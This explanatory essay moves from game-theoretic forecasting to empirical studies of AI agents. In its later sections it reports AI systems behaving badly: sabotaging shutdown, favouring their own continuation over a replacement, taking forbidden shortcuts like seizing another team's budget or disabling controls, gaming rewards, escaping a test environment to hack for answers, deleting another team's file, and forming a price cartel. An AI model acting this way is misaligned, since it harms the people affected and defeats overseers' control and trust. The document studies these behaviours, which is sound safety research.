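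Small errors in a model can also make a forecaster overlook a better outcome. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) describes two players who each choose between two actions. In one state, both earn 1 if their actions match, and in the other, both earn 1 if their actions differ. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which holds, so the forecaster calculates that each will earn 0.5 on average whatever they do.

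In a nearly identical game, each player also has a private clue that by itself reveals almost nothing about the state. But the clues are linked, and reasoning like the generals' leaves only one equilibrium, in which the two actions fit the state almost every time and each player earns close to 1. A forecaster who tested each player separately would find no sign of this coordination.

Morris and Ui also identify games where prediction is safer. In a *potential game*, a single function tracks every player's incentives, as if they all shared one objective. Outcomes that maximise this function, including those that use linked clues, are close to some equilibrium outcome of every nearby game.

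A forecaster can also try to measure how fragile a prediction is. Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, supposes that players learn from the same data but may interpret it differently. In one example, a seller considers paying to enter a market. If the seller and the buyer started from a common prior, they would never trade, so the seller would stay out. If they instead learn from the values of 20 similar goods, and value depends on 10 attributes, there is a 99 per cent chance that the data allow beliefs under which entering is rational. This chance falls to zero as the data accumulate, so the prediction that the seller stays out holds again.

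### Can agents learn to predict each other?

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that two agents who meet often can fail to learn from experience what to expect of each other, even when both are perfectly rational.

Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a penny every day. Ann wins a prize if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to show heads or tails with equal probability, and each can predict the other's probabilities. In Foster and Young's version, the prize is an ice cream, a milkshake, a cola or a bag of crisps, depending on the sides shown, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

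If Ben's past choices lead Ann to predict tails, she will show tails for certain. If Ben predicts well, he will foresee this and show heads, making her prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.

A rational player chooses at random only when exactly indifferent. If Ben thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, he is indifferent only if his tastes for the four prizes make his options equally good at exactly that probability. By any given day he could have reached only finitely many predictions, while his tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that one of those predictions makes him exactly indifferent is zero.

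This argument covers players who think only about the next day, but Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. Their theorem applies to two-player games that are nearly *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Every equilibrium of the game must require both players to randomize among all their actions. Each player's exact payoffs must be private, and the players must learn only from each other's actions. At least one player's prediction is substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning method the players use.

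The result depends on exact rationality. A player willing to give up a tiny amount of payoff could toss a coin when nearly indifferent, and so would be easier to predict. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability to the strategy the other is using. Plausible beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find in games like this one.

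An outside forecaster may predict play better than the players do. If each player chooses the best reply to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium. The forecaster could then predict how many heads Ann will show in a year, though not what she will show tomorrow.

### Repeated play and unspoken deals

When agents' interests are not opposed, repetition creates a different difficulty by producing too many equilibria. In the game from the first section, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Played once, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both defect. If the players repeat it indefinitely and value each round at 90 per cent of the one before, it has many equilibria.

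Defecting forever is still an equilibrium, but so is cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever, because a defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Some equilibria are unequal. For example, the agents could alternate between a round in which both cooperate and one in which only the second does, so that the first averages about 4 and the second about 1.5. The second agent accepts this because it would average only 1 if it were punished for refusing.

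By the *folk theorem*, agents who are patient enough and see each other's actions can reach nearly any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets more than the others could hold it to. Better reasoning doesn't reduce the number of equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, show that small changes in beliefs can make any of these payoffs the only rationalizable ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known final round would narrow the prediction to constant defection, because both agents would defect in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

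Auctions with many rounds of bidding give firms the same opportunity. In 1999 the German government sold ten blocks of radio spectrum to mobile-phone companies. Each new bid on a block had to be at least 10 per cent above the last. Mannesmann, one of the two strongest bidders, opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10.

A 10 per cent increase on 18.18 is almost exactly 20. The other strong bidder, T-Mobil, took this as an offer to split the blocks equally at 20 million, so it bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, and each company won half the blocks at the same low price. The rule on increases was meant to keep the bidding moving, but it let Mannesmann propose a price without talking to its rival.

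Bidders in American spectrum auctions had already used the digits of their bids to send messages. In a 1996–97 sale, US West and McLeod were competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed sure to win and US West had shown no interest in before. McLeod understood this as punishment and stopped bidding in Rochester. It then outbid US West in Iowa, so US West paid nothing for the threat.

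The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied that auction and found that the small fraction of bidders who regularly used such codes or retaliation won more than 40 per cent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than others did. The American regulator later made bidders choose from a list of preset amounts, which removed the spare digits. A firm can still retaliate, but its rival may find the reason harder to guess.

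These firms did not act against their interests, and the German outcome may well have been an equilibrium. The governments had failed to foresee which equilibrium the rules would allow. To find it, the bidders needed only a closer reading of rules that everyone could see.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The bidders in those auctions were people who understood what they were doing, but in 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported that much simpler agents could reach a similar result. They had pricing programs compete in a simulated market, each using *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

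In the main version, two sellers each had a unit cost of 1. The one-round equilibrium price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs settled on prices that earned them about 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. With three sellers, the figure was 64 per cent.

To see why the prices stayed high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This punishment made price cuts unprofitable, as in the repeated game above. But the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this behavior, far too long for most real markets.

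The result also depends on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when the programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they had not tried. So knowing that each program maximises profit is not enough to forecast the price, and a more informed program can charge less.

Agents based on language models don't need the long training. In a 2024 study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market and reached high prices within a few hundred periods. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference to how high the prices went. While planning, the agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid price wars.

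Models that can send messages may not need hints. In 2026 the company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to maximise their bank balances. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a common price to its rivals, who agreed. This was an ordinary cartel, which a forecaster could have expected from the objective and the ability to send messages. It was much harder to foresee whether the rivals would accept, and at what price.

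### What can be forecast without choosing an equilibrium?

In a zero-sum game between two agents, the forecaster can often predict the average result without predicting how either will play. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies has a *value*. One player can guarantee winning at least this much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than this.

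In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock scores 2 and any other win scores 1. Someone who plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time averages exactly 0 against any opponent.

| Opponent plays | Average score of the mixed strategy |
|---|---|
| Rock | ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0 |
| Paper | ¼ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0 |
| Scissors | ¼ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0 |

Even an opponent that is far more capable and knows the mixture cannot expect to win anything. This is an unusually strong forecast, because it is usually very hard to put an upper limit on what a more capable agent can achieve. It also holds in matching pennies. Foster and Young's players can't predict each other, but each can avoid losing much on average by tossing a coin, and Foster and Young use this fact in their proof.

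To guarantee the value of the game, the weaker player must find the right mixture of moves and keep each choice secret until the opponent has moved. Chess also has a value, but no person can calculate the strategy that guarantees it, which is why Deep Blue could beat Kasparov. The opponent must also be unable to act outside the game, for example by looking at the other player's dice.

Where interests overlap, a forecaster may still be able to put an upper limit on the loss from selfish choices. Suppose many drivers travel between two towns. One road always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the journey takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. Selfish driving therefore makes the average journey 4/3 times as long as it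 could be.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved around 2000 that it can never be worse than this, in any road network, if each road's delay rises in a straight line with its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. Let a road with traffic x have a delay of c(x) = ax + b, where a and b are not negative. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium, and g the traffic on it in the best possible arrangement. In equilibrium, no driver could save time by switching at the current delays, so, adding over all the roads,

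Σ f c(f) ≤ Σ g c(f) = Σ g c(g) + Σ a g(f − g).

The product g(f − g) is at most f²/4, so the last sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

Economists and computer scientists call this ratio the *price of anarchy*. The forecaster doesn't need a map or any knowledge of where people are going, but does need to know how delays grow with traffic. If the second road's delay rises with the fourth power of its traffic, the ratio in the example is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the delay curve gets steeper.

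If each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic, the limit for straight-line delays is 5/2. Roughgarden later showed that this limit also applies on average without an equilibrium, when drivers keep changing routes, as long as each does about as well over time as they would have by always taking their best single route. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that drivers have correct expectations, and a more capable agent is more likely to satisfy it.

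People who hand a game over to more capable agents can sometimes improve the result without predicting it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) call a change to the agents' instructions a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves every person at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the agents would have played.

In an example based on theirs, two countries each send a delegate to settle a dispute over land. Each delegate can demand the land or give way, and can come with or without an army. If only one brings an army, that delegate's country always gets 5 and the other gets −5. Bringing an army is therefore the dominant strategy, and both delegates will do so. If both then demand the land, they fight.

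The countries could instead tell their delegates to come unarmed and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

| What the delegates do | Result if both are armed | Result if both are unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands, the other gives way | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both give way | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates now face a game with the same structure and, under their instructions, the same payoffs, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will play it the same way. If they would have fought, they now clash harmlessly; otherwise, nothing changes. Neither country has to know which case it is in or agree with the other about who would have won.

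The delegates must follow their instructions. If a delegate knows that a clash is now harmless and cares about what its country actually wants, it will demand the land more boldly, and the comparison in the table will no longer hold. Each country must also be able to check the other's instructions, since sending an army against an unarmed delegate is worth 5. This may be easier when the delegates are computer programs that both sides can inspect. Even then, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding such an improvement can be computationally hard in large games.

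## Do trained AI systems behave as their objectives would suggest?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries can write and check their delegates' instructions. Engineers who train an AI system have less control. They choose what to reward, but training determines what the system aims at, and they have no reliable way to inspect the result. Forecasting the system's behaviour from its reward therefore requires two assumptions, both of which researchers have tested: that the system has acquired the objective its trainers rewarded, and that it pursues this objective consistently.

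### The reward and the acquired goal

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that this need not produce a program whose goal is reward. The algorithm strengthens whatever internal steps led to the rewarded action, and those steps may have nothing to do with reward. For example, a program might be able to earn unlimited reward by tampering with the reward counter, but if it never does this in training, the algorithm never strengthens that behavior.

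Experiments from the same year show how a program can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, but running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

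In an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues, a program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which an expert partner demonstrated. The program learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following, even though this reduced its reward.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. This can happen even if the designers specified the objective completely. A forecaster who knew CoinRun's reward exactly and had watched the program collect thousands of coins would have been wrong about what it would do when the coin moved. The lower bound from known options would still have applied, but to a utility function the forecaster didn't know.

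A system can also learn to aim at the score itself, since that aim would fit every training case too.

### Do models have stable preferences?

If the reward doesn't determine the objective, a forecaster can try to measure the objective directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). A model should then choose x over y with probability

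Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. If the parrot averages 1, the property right averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also gave a gamble a value closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

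A utility function that fits one set of answers may not extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, every one with more of the feature that made the outcome worth choosing than the last. They compared each version with 30 other statements. A model that chooses the fourth version over a rival statement half the time should choose the stronger fifth version at least as often. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

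| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering made all three models more consistent, but the largest did worse than the middle one. A drop from 50 to 48 per cent between two versions counts as a failure on this test, yet a model that always picks the rival statement passes. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of a model's overall coherence, but they cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply grows with size.

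*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether models' preferences stay the same when the setting changes, using more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts. The models' overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. The change in rates matters to a forecaster whenever the agent faces a risk, because two agents with the same ranking can choose differently. For example, a model that ranks A above B and B above C, and values A at 1 and C at 0, will give up a certain B for an even chance of A or C if it values B at 0.4, but not if it values B at 0.6.

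Forecasting a choice under risk also requires knowing the probabilities the model assigns to outcomes. These may be easier to get, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that models' stated probabilities measure their beliefs relatively well, especially in highly capable models.

A model's stated preferences may not affect what it does. Slama (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that preferences affected how well they did on complex tasks that required them to act. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which models could produce better work to bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. The quality of their work changed when the researchers urged them to try harder, gave them a role to play or made the task look harmful, but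 not when better work would have led to a preferred outcome.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between stated preferences and effort across a range of recent models, though the latest ones were too expensive to test. Someone who took the models' stated preferences as their objective would have wrongly predicted extra effort. The models evidently had room to improve, since they did better when urged on.

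### Are the mistakes of capable models consistent?

A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. If a model always answers 90, its mean squared error is 100, all from bias. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its mean squared error is the same, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

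Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency across repeated attempts. This share was also higher when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same question, although accuracy was about the same, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. Their errors became less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was less clear.

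In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

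Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise without a model becoming less predictable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 5 and 15. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind them were not seriously wrong. Where an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that models tend to develop a wrong goal and pursue it steadily through ordinary tasks, but not against forecasts based on a flawed proxy. The models were also much weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026.

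### When the honest route is blocked

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that many agents will avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if their goals differ. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that language models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. If a model is told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

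*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a test that separates such explanations. The test consists of seven workplace tasks for computer-using agents, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running although its team is short of budget. It can scale services down and request an extension, or it can take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use a higher-priority account or to disable the controls that are about to shut a machine down. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent must find it among the files and tools.

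Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results did not depend on the agents' own reports. After making two corrections based on the logs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 runs (5.1 per cent) in which the agent took a shortcut. Their figures imply the following counts for the eight versions.

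| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but the agent is under observation | 6 |
| The same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

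Limiting the agent's options by blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Adding urgency by telling the agent that success was critical had no effect.

Comparing the two versions with a permitted shortcut tests whether usefulness itself matters. The rate of shortcut-taking was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut didn't help. A forecaster who reasons from objectives would expect this difference. There would be no difference if models took shortcuts just because the rules allowed them or because they came across the tools. Neither version involves rule-breaking, so the comparison can't show directly that usefulness leads models to break rules, but the results from the blocked version suggest that it does.

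A forecaster who assumed that the agents cared only about finishing the task would still have been wrong most of the time, because the agent didn't take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs with a blocked route. Some agents may have failed to find the shortcut, but others refrained from using it. For example, when GPT-5.5 couldn't cover the budget shortfall by official means, it reported the amount still missing and left the task unfinished.

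Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. All the models had the same tasks, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the tasks alone.

Ambiguous instructions explain part of the behaviour. Making the policy vague raised the count from 4 to 14. In a follow-up on three tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. But in 69 of the 83 cases that a review of the logs supported, the agent had opened the policy or another document stating the limits before it took the shortcut. In 74 of the 83, it had tried the official route first.

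All this is evidence that agents use means that help with their assigned task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not test whether agents with different final goals converge on the same means. They also found no sign of coherent planning against users.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If training rewards success and gaining power helps an agent succeed, one might expect more training to produce more reasoning about power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then to produce the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. After that, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to maths problems and working code.

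Alparslan and colleagues gave each version the same 76 prompts about situations such as an impending shutdown. Another model judged whether the responses contained reasoning associated with aims such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving people.

| Version of OLMo-3 | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning, before reinforcement learning | 38.2% |
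| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise from 25.0 to 46.1 per cent came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly chance, since the rate was much lower shortly before and after it, and a single response changes the rate by 1.3 points. The later fall is large enough to take more seriously, and it contradicts the simple prediction that reinforcement learning steadily increases such reasoning.

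The fall is weaker evidence against the convergence theorems. A model that solves maths problems in training has no shutdown to avoid and no resources to seize, so its rewards give it little reason to learn to do either. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggest that this kind of training may not create open-ended pressure to seek power.

The measurements also have problems. A second model judging the same responses agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. Responses could also be no longer than 1,024 tokens (units of text), so if later versions reasoned at greater length, the judges may have seen fewer finished answers.

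### Would a model vote for its own replacement?

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because its developers may have trained it to say no. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depends on which system it is told it is. The model is first told that it is a deployed system, shown the test scores of a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. It is then shown the same scores but told that it is the candidate. A model could reasonably judge a one-point gain either too small or large enough to justify switching, but its answer shouldn't change with its role. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when it is in that role and switching to the candidate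 when it is the candidate.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Random answers would produce the opposite reversal just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues found it to be extremely rare. They also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. Models playing the candidate mostly agreed with the outsider's verdict, but those with the highest rates departed from it when they played the deployed system. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to replacement.

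The rates of resistance showed no link with capability, whereas the convergence thesis would lead a forecaster to expect some resistance and probably more of it in models that are better at identifying what helps them. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, though the two models had similar scores on a hard science test. The rate was 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 61.3 per cent for its successor, GPT-5.2.

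Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Here are the results for two versions of a Qwen3 model.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The candidate is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The candidate is a fine-tuned version of the old model | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

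An agent that needed to survive to reach some goal would have little reason to give way because of one sentence in a prompt. The results look at least as much like a model arguing for whichever side it was assigned. The model that reasons first may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, making a low rate harder to interpret. A low rate may not reflect good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to hand over to nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores.

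*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. It rated the evidence for six of the properties, including self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation and strategic deception, as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The studies' most common weakness was artificial test conditions, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how later ones would behave.

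### Cheating on tasks

Cheating tests forecasts from objectives more directly, because a forecaster can often spot a loophole in a scoring rule in advance. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, 2022) studies how capability affects the use of loopholes. In one simulation, a program controls some of the cars on a motorway that other cars are trying to join. The designers want short journeys but reward the program for average speed.

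Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten slow to 80 kilometres an hour, so the average speed is 80. If it never joins, nine cars travel at 100 and one stands still, so the average is 90. In the experiment, less capable programs let cars join. More capable ones blocked the slip road, which raised the reward but left some drivers stuck. The change was sudden, so a forecaster would have missed it by extrapolating from the weaker programs, but might have foreseen it by studying the reward.

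Modern language models also exploit loopholes. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Their behaviour is consistent with aiming for a high score, but not with aiming to show honestly what they could do, which was the purpose of the test.

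Misunderstood rules can't explain every such case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a hacking exercise and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to search the records for cheating may have missed some.

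In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

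| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Two of the most capable models here cheated least, although Pan and colleagues' results might suggest that the most capable would cheat most. All of these models could have gained from the same loopholes, so knowing the task isn't enough to predict how often a model will cheat. Differences in training probably matter more. The low rates are encouraging, but a more capable model may be better at cheating in ways that a test doesn't detect. AISI warns that such a model could do more harm even if it cheats no more often.

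Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model's record on small tasks predicts its behaviour on important ones. Some support comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, cited by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A forecaster who considered only what training had rewarded would not have predicted this. On the other hand, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that raising the stakes of a task did not change how often models took shortcuts.
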